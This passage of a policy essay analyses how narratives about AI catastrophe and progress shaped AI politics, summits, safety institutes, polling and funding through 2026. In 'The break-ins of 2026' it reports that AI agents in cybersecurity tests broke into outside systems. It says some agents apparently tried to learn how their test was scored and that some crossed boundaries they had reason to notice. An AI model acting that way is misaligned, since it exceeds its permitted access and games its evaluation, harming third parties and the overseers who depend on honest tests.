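Leach blames industry for these ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but also reports that 21 people testified, which would put industry's share closer to half. The timing doesn't fit well either. Leach's example of a company planting the idea of inevitability is an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia, who said at the third hearing that the genie was out of the bottle, but Booker had used the same image at the first. Senators may well have absorbed such ideas from companies over the years, but these transcripts can't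 show that.

For a while the two American parties hardly differed on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states around the start of 2022 and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties, even for regulation, which they explain by AI not yet belonging to an established policy area. A sponsor could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing or job interviews, bring in academics whom neither party distrusted, and avoid subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. They call this "subsystem shopping". It became harder after 2022, as lobbyists organised and the bills became stricter. Only about 2% of the legislators they wrote to answered the survey, so the case studies are stronger evidence.

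### From safety to security

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, where safety was one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusion. By the Paris summit in February 2025, Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report on their largest models. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in France.

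| Summit | What the governments called their text | How they wrote about danger | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Safety as one of three goals | Both signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | Credit to the earlier safety summits; risks to the integrity of information | Neither signed |
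| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | "secure" and "trusted" AI | Both signed |

The Paris statement focuses less on opportunity than its reputation suggests. The signatories still wrote of trust and safety, and most of what they added concerned jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. They dropped the language of catastrophe, but the new material was closer to the critique of AI's present harms than to Vance's speech. Britain, unlike Vance, said it refused to sign because the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

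The organisers in Delhi grouped their work under "People, Planet and Progress", and nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the resulting declaration. One analyst has observed that it contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". If so, the language had changed greatly in the 27 months since the Bletchley summit. But the omission may reflect the need for a text bland enough for the United States, China and Britain all to sign, more than it reflects what governments believed. The United States had refused to sign the Paris text, and its chief delegate in Delhi, Michael Kratsios, said that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

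Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues treat the American renaming as a sign that the subject was turning partisan.

Both changes were defeats for the catastrophe narrative in language but not in substance. The British government said that its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious dangers, such as AI helping people to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The American centre received a similar list of priorities. Both bodies therefore kept the old agenda's work on mass casualties, under the heading of national security, while the government ministers who renamed them cut the work on discrimination. Advocates of the present-harms critique lost more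 than people worried about catastrophe did.

Legislators outside the summits were also less focused on opportunity than the speeches implied. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. In September California adopted SB 53, a law on the largest models that defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is a much smaller catastrophe than Bostrom's, and a court could recognise it much more easily.

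### Three manifestos and what they leave out

Oldenburg and Papyshev offer a way to trace which camp's ideas appeared in which policy. They compare three texts, from Marc Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), by asking what future each describes, who wins and loses, what technology is for, and how much people can still change.

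| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future to fear | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | Stagnation and regulation | AI that deepens existing inequality |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | The communities affected |
| The remedy | An international "off switch" | Build faster | Refuse harmful systems; pay people who take part in research |

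Their main finding is that each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This helps explain why the camps don't engage with each other's arguments, since each sees a turning point and denies that the others have found it. They then look for the same habit in government and see it in Biden's order, where officials used the amount of computation behind a model, 10^26 operations, as a stand-in for danger, and in Trump's order of January 2025, which presents AI as a race that the United States has to win. They consider Britain's institute mixed because its research agenda covered misuse and bias as well as loss of control.

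One text per camp is a narrow base, as the paper acknowledges in calling the study a snapshot. Manifestos are also a poor place to look for doubt because they are written to persuade, so a sample of them will make any camp look dogmatic. MIRI holds an extreme position within its own camp, and many people who signed the 2023 statement think that catastrophe is unlikely and that careful engineering can prevent it. A comparison of, say, ten documents from each camp might find as much disagreement within the camps as between them.

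A resemblance between a manifesto and an executive order could mean that one influenced the other or that both drew on the mood of the time. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the officials involved to find out.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that governments watch what AI systems do, collect cases of harm and adjust the rules as they learn. People worried about extinction reply that the first clear failure might be the worst one. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but they leave the question open.

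### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into the computer systems of other organisations.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter came out two days before Anthropic's first disclosure and does not mention hacking, although many people associate it with the break-ins. The signatories fear that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

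The statement asks for a way to slow or stop AI development, which a person can want without wanting development to stop. Journalists reported a stronger demand. ABC13 Houston ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which implied that staff wanted development to slow immediately or soon. Some of them did. In the personal comments beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that AI's ability to create better AI could reach a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and that people had to coordinate to slow the race towards that point if they were to survive. Others wrote more mildly about democratic control or the public interest. The shared text opens with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", so the signatories began with a progress narrative and attached a condition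 to it.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026) urged Congress to listen before it was too late. Brad Carson, a former congressman, campaigns for AI regulation, so he had been waiting for such a moment, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. In November Amodei said he wanted a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

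David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. California's government drew a different lesson from the break-ins. It sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On that reading, the attack was a case of corporate negligence, and treating it as a machine uprising excuses the company.

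The technical findings give the sceptics a good deal of support. The evaluator METR concluded that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases. The evidence does not support the film-like story of agents escaping captivity to gain power.

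But Anthropic also judged that its models had behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and continued anyway. An agent that crosses a boundary it has reason to notice in order to complete its task is a small example of what Bostrom's side had warned about. So the negligence and safety readings are compatible, and a regulator could act on either. But the break-ins are weak evidence about extinction, because they show the tendency only at a scale where people could catch it and repair the damage.

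### Worried voters with other priorities

Any public demand for action should appear in polls, and polls do show worry. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties. In September, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Few Americans considered AI a top political issue before the break-ins. In May, Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 American adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Fewer than 1% mentioned advancing technology, against 26% for the government or poor leadership and 15% for the cost of living. Technology had not exceeded 1% in any of the previous six months. AI did slightly better when people chose from a list of issues. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it ranked 29th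 of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. In another poll from before the break-ins, reported by the magazine The Argument, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought that AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as important.

That last result shows the familiar gap between how much an issue worries people and how high they rank it among their priorities. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would change those priorities.

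Congressional staff correctly judged that AI was a low priority for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most in the November elections, and 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation. Democratic and Republican staffers named AI at nearly the same rate. With so few voters thinking about AI, neither party had claimed the issue, and in July Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

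Something like the crisis Yank-Jacobs had in mind then occurred, though it was mild, and voters' leading issues did not change. In late October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported similar results. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. AI may still have gained ground, because an issue can double from 6% and remain far behind inflation, but it did not become important enough to worry incumbents.

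The same article mentions a separate poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A council can act on such opposition soon by refusing planning permission. The poll fits the message experiments, in which messages about concrete worries did better than messages about extinction. Data centres may be the first AI issue over which ordinary voters punish a politician.

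### Narrative, events, China and company interests

The catastrophe narrative about AI meets the requirement that the warning come before the decision, since Bostrom's book appeared nine years before the Bletchley summit. But the narrative had little effect on its own during those years. Obama's officials considered the argument in 2016 and declined to act, while Sunak acted on much the same argument in 2023. By then, ChatGPT had given ministers a capable AI they could try on their phones, and Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies had publicly endorsed the warning.

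Wording is a better guide to the catastrophe narrative's influence on AI policy than it was for asteroids, because the structure of the AI rules also matches the narrative. When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, the draft mainly targeted uses of AI that harm people now, such as biased hiring software and some kinds of biometric surveillance, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The final law of 2024 adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. ChatGPT alone would explain some new rules, but it does not so easily explain why legislators singled out the biggest models. The complaints people had about ChatGPT in 2023, such as cheating, copyright and false information, apply to small models too. Stricter rules for larger models make most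 sense as a response to worries about what the next, even larger models will be able to do.

A similar threat is hard to find for a fair comparison, so the comparison has to come from within the history of AI policy. In 2025 governments stopped using the language of catastrophe, although the warnings continued, the models improved and the danger had not shrunk. The American government had changed hands, and its new leaders included admirers of Andreessen's version of the progress narrative. The election explains the timing of the 2025 turn better than any argument does. Advocates of the catastrophe narrative kept what they had already built into institutions, which is the pattern Downs described. The safety institutes, under new names, continued to test models for weapons risks.

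People cite rivalry with China to argue both for and against controls on AI, so it explains less than either side supposes. Andreessen's allies use it to argue against rules, as senators did at the 2023 hearings. Yet the two institutes survived on national security grounds, and in June 2026, before any of the break-ins became public, the American government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Part of what looks like a response to runaway agents in 2026 was therefore a response to how useful strong models would be to an enemy. The letter's signatories treated rivalry as part of the problem, since every country and company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

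Company interest is the rival explanation that needs the most care. A waiting period that binds every frontier laboratory would preserve the current ranking, which would benefit leaders such as Anthropic. A company facing lawsuits over its tests also has reason to say that the whole industry needs supervision. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible as a partial explanation. It accounts less well for the breadth of support, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis run companies that compete fiercely with Anthropic and would not all gain from freezing the same ranking. Most of the employees who signed in July hold, or hope to hold, shares in companies that profit from speed. Before they had anything to protect, many of these companies' founders already believed that AI could kill everyone, so the belief is hard to treat as a marketing invention, though lawyers may still have influenced the timing of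 each appeal.

The break-ins probably contributed more to the reversal of 2026 than any of the essays. They happened at several companies within weeks, and repetition of that kind tends to open a policy window. They also gave ministers an event to cite. Britain's October announcement on incidents involving autonomous agents came after them. Most of the pressure for a change of course came from the people who build the systems, and American voters had not asked for one. In November, Amodei was still describing the law he wanted from Congress.

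## Who pays for work on AI risk

Foundations and governments were already paying for work on AI risk while Amodei was asking Congress for a law. Budgets show an institution's priorities better than its speeches do, but nobody publishes a reliable total of this spending.

### Foundations

Most private funding for work on AI risk comes from a few foundations and donor advisers. The figures below are estimates from mid-2026, based on grant lists, posts by staff members and, in one case, a job advertisement.

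| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | A staff member's public post |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Half a year's growth, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A guess at one programme's share of $1 billion |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
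| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of an announced range |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million | Mixed |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the total of the grants it lists publicly under two funds, one for advanced AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. It includes some work on other dangers and omits any grants the foundation keeps private. Coefficient gave roughly $1 billion to all its causes, including malaria, in 2025, and the forecast is that it will give about as much to AI work alone in 2026.

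The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the summer. Its work on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Nobody outside the foundation knows how much of the $1 billion will go to that work, so the $250 million figure is the least certain of the large ones.

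Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is probably directing less than $350 million a year. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that rise gives about $350 million. But the $89 million was probably out of date when Longview posted it, in which case some of the rise belongs to 2025. A member of its team says it directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, which would leave less than $30 million of the $89 million for the seven years before.

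The table's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones that make their own grants. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they don't report, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and had received cryptocurrency worth some $665 million in 2021. The totals could easily be wrong by a third, so a large rise in 2026 is more certain than its exact size.

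Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had all been in the field for years. Within months, the warnings of 2023 changed what governments said, but there is little sign that they won over many rich people. Coefficient, which mostly spends one couple's fortune, gave more than half of the total in both years. MacArthur gave a similar share of nuclear philanthropy just before it left that field.

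Fast growth makes it harder to choose grants well. Only about 30 of Coefficient's grant-makers seem to work mainly on AI, so $1 billion a year works out to more than $30 million for each of them to allocate.

### The British institute and the October package

Britain documents its public spending on AI risk unusually well. In April 2023, a month before company leaders signed the extinction statement, the government put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Ministers wanted it to build British capability as well as make the models safe. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

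The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a financial year. In the June 2025 spending review, ministers allotted it £240 million. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets for a year longer. Over three or four years, £240 million is £60 million to £80 million a year, which fits the institute's own figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading the use of AI, so the safety money was already part of a growth budget.

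HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, but did not give the period it covers. Spread over two years, the money would nearly double the institute's budget, and over four it would increase it by less than half. The new Chancellor, John Healey, added two more security items in his Budget four days later.

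| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats, developing vaccines and treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing models and setting technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence |
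| National Agentic Security Unit (28 October) | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems outside their intended controls |
| Cybersecurity in public services (28 October) | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £621 million in the items announced on 24 October. The security programmes, in the first four rows of the table, make up two-thirds of that. Much of the rest backs British chip design and AI companies. Research on how AI will change employment got £10 million a year. None of the security programmes deals with discrimination or surveillance.

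The largest item, £100 million of the £165 million, funds a laboratory that is only partly about AI risk. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a laboratory that will use AI to spot outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines, which would help against ordinary flu as much as against a virus designed with a chatbot. The government also advertises up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, which they will provide as credits for using their models, access and technical support. Running a model usually costs a company less than it charges, so the contribution probably costs the two companies less than its face value, and it teaches the laboratory's scientists to work with their products.

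HM Treasury presents security as a condition of growth. "The economic opportunities from AI will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats, it says. It adds that the package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, had already made a similar argument in *AI Security Institute*, when the institute changed its name in February 2025. After describing the prosperity that AI could bring, Kyle told Parliament that "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks".

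Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, had put more weight on growth. In a speech published by the UK government, she promised the "fastest AI adoption in the G7". Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK's position as AI world leader* reports that a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum technology came with it. The government also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £400 million for a supercomputer's chips, more than three times the institute's extra money.

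The growth argument makes prevention easy to justify. According to Koopman (2026), the Treasury cited estimates in *Budget 2026* that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In an economy of about £3 trillion, the low figure is worth about £12 billion in the first year. The whole package of about £700 million would pay for itself if it saved 6% of that, so the Treasury can justify it without estimating the probability of extinction.

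The argument that safety helps growth supports only some kinds of prevention. Testing models, watching for disease outbreaks and fixing weak computer systems all help AI spread with fewer accidents. The employees' letter in July asked governments to make it possible to slow AI down, but a minister who values safety for the sake of growth has no reason to pay for those preparations.

### The American counterpart

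The United States has most of the leading AI companies but spends far less than Britain on its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Federal Budget IQ reports that for fiscal 2026 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11 million. Britain's £66 million is roughly eight times as much. The comparison leaves out American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories, which also study dangerous AI capabilities but don't publish what they spend on it.

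The White House requested $28 million for the centre in fiscal 2027 while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, which suggests that someone in the administration valued the centre. The budget office lists faster innovation and America's "marketplace dominance" as the first purposes of the extra money, ahead of testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The request had not become law by 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) spending bill was still a draft.

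A separate bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Authorising money only sets how much Congress may later provide. In June, before the break-ins became public, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

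### Did the warnings produce the British money?

The British package easily meets the requirement that the warning come first, since Bostrom's book was already twelve years old and a previous government had held a summit on the subject. Its wording fits the catastrophe narrative less well, because the Treasury's passage on security mentions cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats but not extinction or catastrophe. The £40 million unit comes closest to that narrative, because its job is to deal with AI systems that are out of control.

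Cyberattacks are a rough comparison. They already cost British hospitals and companies money, and a minister can explain them without any story about the end of civilisation. The package included £154 million to counter them, more than the institute's £120 million, so funding on this scale evidently did not require a catastrophe narrative. Americans heard the same warnings about AI, often from people who live in the United States, but Congress gave the testing centre about $10 million.

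Other causes explain the timing better than the warnings do. The break-ins had been in the news since July, which almost fully explains the new unit. A new Chancellor was presenting a first Budget and wanted to promote British chips and AI companies as well as security. The companies' £200 million also made the biosecurity laboratory cheaper for the government.

The catastrophe narrative did more for the package in 2023 than in 2026, because in 2023 it helped turn a taskforce with a mixed purpose into a permanent institute with more than 100 technical staff. When the break-ins opened a policy window, Healey had an existing organisation to fund. Kingdon would expect early advocates to benefit in this way. The American centre had less to build on because it began small and the government that created it then left office.

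### Next to the data centres

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to about $740 billion, roughly 400 times the $1.8 billion that foundations may give to AI risk, and campaigners quote ratios like this because they sound damning.

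The ratio can't show that safety work is underfunded, though. Capital spending goes to buildings, chips and power equipment, including some for Amazon's warehouses, while safety funding mostly pays for people's time. A country may spend hundreds of times more on building bridges than on inspecting them, but to judge whether it spends too little on inspection, someone has to find out whether the inspectors are missing cracks. The comparison also leaves out the companies' own safety teams and any secret government work.

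It would be more useful to know what the next $10 million would buy. Obernolte took this approach in arguing for $100 million, saying that $20 million could not cover the duties the bill would give the centre. Foundations could publish how many good proposals they turn away. Jones's case for far larger American spending also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

### Paying for the story

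Some of the money on both sides goes on persuading people, and the methods are much the same.

Fellowships place experts in government offices that lack them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), pays for fellows to work on AI and biosecurity in Congress and federal agencies. Critics complained in 2023 that a foundation worried about extinction was staffing the offices that would write the rules. Later that year it emerged that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

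Defenders of both programmes said the donors didn't direct the fellows. That is probably true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a donor can influence policy by choosing which kind of expert a senator gets for free.

In the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, both sides had something to gain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, campaigned against the bill. The draft made it an offence to lie to the state, but some opponents claimed that programmers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded an AI safety testing company that could have gained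 customers from the bill. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out.

Companies also lobby directly. OpenAI spent $260,000 lobbying the federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024 across all its interests. Companies don't always lobby against public spending on safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson runs, says AI companies were among the two dozen signatories of a letter it organised supporting more money for NIST.

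The largest sums have gone into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on American campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main backers of Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single, light set of national rules instead of state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on large AI models. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, started a network called Public First in late 2025 and hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

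By those early figures, opponents of strict rules had much more to spend on elections, while people worried about catastrophe had much more to spend on research and advocacy. Combining each side's money into one total would hide this difference. Election money also doesn't always pay for a narrative. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, ran advertisements in 2024 that never mentioned cryptocurrency. An AI super PAC can similarly defeat a candidate without persuading voters that AI is safe.

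Donors mostly fund people who already agree with them, so money explains how widely a message spreads better than it explains why its proponents believe it. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was concerned about AI before there was an industry for its grants to restrain, and Andreessen was celebrating software long before anyone proposed to license it. This history counts against the claim, made in each camp, that the other side's money proves its arguments are insincere. Financial interest is still worth checking on both sides. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic, which would probably cope with strict rules better than a small rival.

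### Funders behind both stories

Several of the largest funders support both narratives. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy set up an Abundance and Growth Fund of at least $120 million over three years to speed up scientific progress and remove obstacles to building homes and energy supplies. The fund supports the progress narrative. In effect, so does the foundation's much larger spending on global health, which continues the work behind the fall in child deaths that Rosling described. The growth fund spends about $40 million a year, a twenty-fifth of what the foundation may give to AI risk in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds AI safety research alongside a larger portfolio that helps scientists use AI and make it more capable.

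A funder who thinks, as Roser does, that growth has made life better and that one technology could end it has good reason to pay for both growth and work on risk. The OpenAI Foundation is in a more awkward position because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Its budget for making AI safe will grow if investors expect the company to succeed, and shrink if governments slow the company down.
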